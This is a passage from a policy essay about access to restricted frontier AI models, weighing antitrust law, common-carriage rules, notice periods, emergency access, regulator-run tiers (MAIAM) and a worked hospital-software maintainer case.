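A real safety restriction that met these conditions would normally be acceptable. The second condition is the hardest to apply. Almost every organization has a legitimate need to secure its software, so applying the condition literally would end the restriction. An auditor could more realistically check whether the seller refuses competitors more often than it refuses similar firms that don't compete with it.

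### What competition law requires

Under US law, a company can usually choose whom it sells to. The Sherman Act forbids monopolization, but the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision confirmed that the Act creates no general duty to deal with other companies. JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Defeat Of Heart Rate Data Monopolization Claims* describes how an appeals court applied this rule to a company that had stopped sharing heart-rate data.

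Two narrow exceptions may apply. The first comes from the 1985 *Aspen Skiing* case, in which the owner of three ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. ProMarket explains that a monopolist can break the law by ending an established business relationship if it gives up short-term profit to drive out a competitor. The second exception covers "essential facilities", which competitors cannot do without, but Network Law Review notes that the Supreme Court is very skeptical of such claims.

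*The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) calls the current standard for duty-to-deal cases "virtually impossible to satisfy". Some former enforcers think companies exaggerate how well the law protects them from these claims. Kanter (2026), in *Antitrust for the AI Era*, cites a 2020 decision that rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended them. Kades, speaking as a Justice Department official, also argued that *Trinko* protects companies less than they say.

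Even on Kanter's reading, a hospital that couldn't get Mythos would probably lose in court. It would have to show that Anthropic has monopoly power, which is difficult while OpenAI sells a comparable model. The hospital also doesn't compete with Anthropic and has never had access to the model. A rival security firm that Anthropic cut off after years of profitable sales would have a better case.

Competition law can also discourage companies from agreeing on fair rules. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the claim rests largely on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI leaders' public replies. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver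 for certain kinds of safety conversations". A shared list of banned customers could be even riskier, because courts often treat a joint boycott more harshly than one company's refusal to sell. Common eligibility criteria, like a joint limit on sales, would therefore be safer with government approval.

### Treating AI providers like common carriers

A common carrier must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, without unfair discrimination. English innkeepers had a similar duty by the fourteenth century, and US law later imposed such duties on railroads and telephone companies. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a version for AI. Providers could not unreasonably discriminate among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed or access to model versions. They would also have to publish their policies on refusing service, and could not use confidential information from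 a customer's app to compete with it.

| Seller's decision | US antitrust law today | Proposed neutrality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a new customer that fails its security checks | Legal | Legal if similar customers face the same checks |
| Refuses a qualified firm because it is a competitor | Usually legal | Illegal |
| Cuts off a competitor after years of profitable sales | Illegal only in narrow cases, and only for a monopolist | Illegal without a legitimate reason |
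| Charges everyone more for a stronger version | Legal | Legal |

Common carriage can work for dangerous goods. US railroads must carry chlorine, for example, but can require safety precautions. A similar rule could require an AI provider to serve every qualified security team while still letting it check who the team's members are.

The weak point is the phrase "similarly situated", because a seller can nearly always find some difference between two customers. Ramzanali and Rajan also want to exempt measures against misuse, but their sample bill provides only that nothing in the rule *requires* a provider to protect against malicious activity. It should provide that nothing *prevents* a provider from doing so.

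### Notice before a cut-off

In 2025, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to some Claude models, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. OpenAI never completed the purchase. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Cursor about 11 weeks' notice that it would lose access to OpenAI's models. Reuters reports that OpenAI has since abandoned that cut-off (*OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*, 2026). A new deal with SpaceX keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, according to Constantin (*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). The long notice may have helped by giving the companies time to negotiate.

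European law gives cloud customers a right to switch providers on two months' notice. As Constantin noted in August, it doesn't protect customers whose provider ends their service, and nobody has ruled on whether it covers AI models sold through an API.

A rule could require sellers to give customers 90 days' notice before cutting off access, except in a security emergency, when an outside review would have to follow within a week of the cut-off. The seller would sometimes have to keep serving a customer it no longer trusted. The rule also wouldn't protect customers from a government order like the one in June unless it bound officials too. Security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, urged the administration to reverse that order, arguing that it hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

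### When a restriction should end

A defender-first window could end on a fixed date or when enough users have installed the fixes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, combines the two approaches. If the software maker fixes a flaw within the usual 90 days, users generally get another 30 days to install the fix before Project Zero publishes the details.

A fixed end date for the restricted-access period is easier to enforce, but it may come too early. Ending the period once enough users have installed a repair ties release to the remaining danger, but a few slow users could delay release for everyone. Suppose 70% of hospitals install a repair within six weeks, 85% within twelve weeks and 90% only after a year. If the period ended at 90%, everyone would wait 40 extra weeks for another 5% of hospitals. A better rule would end the period at 85% or after four months, whichever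 came first, and let someone other than the seller decide on any extension. Some slow defenders would still be unprotected when the period ended.

### Who gets a place

Sellers could reserve places for open-source maintainers, small organizations and allied countries. Linux distributors already have a private mailing list where they learn about serious flaws before the public does. Its membership criteria are public, small projects can qualify, and flaws stay secret for no more than 14 days.

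Admitting more partners also gives attackers more accounts to steal. If each partner has an independent 0.1% chance of losing control of its account during the window, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 200 partners and 86% with 2,000. The seller can close a stolen account, or avoid the risk by scanning a small organization's code itself instead of giving the organization an account.

Promises of access are harder to keep when they are made to other countries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the COVAX program was meant to share vaccines among rich and poor countries, but it fell well behind its targets in 2021, partly because India restricted exports from the program's largest supplier. A French hospital's access to a restricted model would be similarly unreliable if the US government could withdraw it overnight, so the government would have to guarantee that access along with the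 seller.

### Emergency access

The refusals Hugging Face met during its July investigation show why some defenders need access within hours. US drug regulation has a precedent for this. In an emergency, the Food and Drug Administration can authorize an experimental drug for one patient by telephone, and the doctor sends the paperwork afterwards.

A seller could give an incident responder 72 hours of access after confirming the request by calling the victim on a published number or checking with a national cybersecurity agency. The seller would need staff on duty at all times to make these checks. Criminals would pretend to be victims, so emergency access should initially cover only tasks such as reading logs and analyzing malware, not attacking other systems.

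### Dividing control among institutions

If only the executive branch can test a powerful model, legislators and judges have to rely on the executive's account of what the model can do. Congress faced a similar problem with budget figures, and in 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office to produce its own figures. Congress could also create a technical office with guaranteed access to frontier models, and courts could appoint experts with the same access when a company challenged a ban. Each additional office would need strong security. All of them would still depend on the company hosting the model, so a law would have to stop the company from cutting them off.

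Outside researchers need similar protection. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that research access isn't fully impartial if AI companies choose the researchers, limit what they can study and decide when to revoke access. They propose new nonprofit institutions with permanent funding from governments, industry and philanthropists. Industry money could compromise the institutions' independence, so no single donor should be able to close one by withdrawing its funding.

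Governments also need rules for their own use of AI. A law could extend limits like Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to every model the Defense Department uses, and have an inspector general check the department's records. The main weakness is that a president could remove the inspector, as President Trump did with more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. Sending the records to a congressional committee as well would make abuse harder to hide.

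Another rule could require developers to disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. If a public model scores 60% on a test, an internal model scores 80%, and scores have recently risen by five points a month, the internal model is about four months ahead. Disclosure would help reveal whether a company was keeping its best model for itself, but it might push rivals to race. The regulator would have to choose the tests, since a company could otherwise pick ones that hid its lead.

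Finally, governments could pay for models that no company controls. Konwinski wants a research commons with frontier-scale computing and top scientists from many institutions, but concedes that it wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets. Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus illustrates how large the gap is. Its biggest version, released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. A public budget of $1 billion a year would be about a twentieth of what Anthropic was spending on computing for future models in the first half of 2026.

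A public model well behind the frontier can still support research and teaching. If it caught up, its managers would face the same choice as Anthropic and OpenAI between publishing a dangerous model and deciding who can use it.

### Letting regulators run the tiers

Toh and Jain would take access decisions away from companies. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM), proposed in September 2026, has three tiers:

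| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously; open weights are suitable |
| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Mostly registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable or consequential systems | Vetted organizations, with full logging and no public weights |

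Regulators would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and proven safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety)

This rule is cautious, but it covers many systems. A fairly weak system for running a hospital's power supply would go in the top tier because failure could kill patients. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably go there too, since both are at the frontier and can work for long periods without supervision. Individual subscribers would then lose access to them, so MAIAM would be far more restrictive than today's arrangements.

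Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to run the tiers. Bodies that are independent of developers are not necessarily independent of government. CAISI, for example, belongs to the department that issued the June export-control order. Toh and Jain also suggest an international standards body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Such a body would spread influence among countries, but the task force cannot compel anyone to follow its standards.

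The objection that MAIAM simply moves the gatekeeper into government is therefore serious. A regulator has no competing product to protect and usually answers to courts, but it can still favor some developers over others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out smaller and open-source developers when they previewed the unpublished US framework.

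Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and expect broad access to the middle tier to reduce the problem. But their formula for how widely a model may spread depends only on its risks and safeguards. As a model's capability rises, fewer people are allowed to use it, and the formula doesn't account for the power those people gain. MAIAM doesn't specify deadlines, appeals or limits on government use, and would be safer with them. It would also help if one body wrote the criteria, another decided applications and a court heard appeals.

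### A hospital-software maintainer

In a hypothetical case, a five-person company maintains free software that 400 hospitals use to send test results. The company applies for access to a restricted cybersecurity model to check its code, and the seller refuses. The company lacks phishing-resistant logins, has no plan for handling newly found flaws, and let two employees share an account. Each application takes three weeks, the company can fix any problem within a day, and the model goes on public sale in week 9.

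If the seller names one problem at a time, the company succeeds on its fourth application, in week 12. By then, attackers have had the public version for three weeks. The rules would change its position as follows:

| Rule | Effect on the maintainer |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | It fixes all three problems first and gets access in week 3 |
| Full reasons for refusal | It gets access on its second application, in week 6 |
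| Appeal | Little, because the seller's reasons were valid |
| Equal terms | It can object if the seller accepted a similar company with the same problems |
| Competition law on refusal to deal | Nothing, since it isn't a competitor and had no earlier access |
| Notice before a cut-off | Nothing until it has access |
| Window tied to repairs | Public sale may wait until most hospitals have updated |
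| Reserved places | It competes with other small maintainers instead of large companies, but still has to pass the security checks |
| Emergency access | If attackers strike in week 4, it can analyze the attack within hours |
| Access for independent bodies | A public research institute could check the code for it |
| Rules for government buyers | If they cover software flaws, an agency that finds one must report it instead of keeping it for spying |
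| Disclosure of internal models | It learns how soon stronger attack tools may arrive |
| Public research model | It can start at once with a weaker model |
| MAIAM | A regulator sets the conditions for access, but the company still needs vetting |

Published criteria help this company most and require little of the seller. But if the model then finds 200 flaws and each takes one developer a day to repair, five developers working on nothing else would need eight weeks. Even with access in week 3, they would finish in week 11, two weeks after the public sale begins. Money for more developers might protect the hospitals better than a faster application.
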